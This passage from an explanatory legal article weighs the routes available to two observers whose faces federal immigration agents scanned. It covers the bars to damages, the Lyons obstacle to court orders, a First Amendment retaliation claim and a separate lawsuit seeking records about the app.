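These plaintiffs have good reason to seek court orders rather than damages. Section 1983 does not normally cover federal agents, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court left very little room to sue them for damages directly under the Constitution. But *Lyons* makes court orders hard to get too. In September 2025 the Supreme Court suspended an order restricting immigration stops in Los Angeles, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh cited *Lyons* in explaining his vote. A demand to delete stored face data may avoid this problem, because the government still holds the data even if agents never stop the plaintiff again.

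The observers also have a First Amendment argument, which does not depend on whether a scan is a search. The First Circuit, which covers Maine, held in *Glik v. Cunniffe* (2011) that the amendment protects people who film police in public. If agents scanned Hilton and Fagan to punish or frighten them for watching, that could be unlawful retaliation even if anyone may look at their faces. The government could answer that it was identifying people who might obstruct an arrest, so the outcome may depend on what the agents said and did.

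As of December 2026, no court was known to have ruled on whether the scans themselves are constitutional. Some basic facts about the app are still disputed or secret, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law has sued separately for records of how agents use it.
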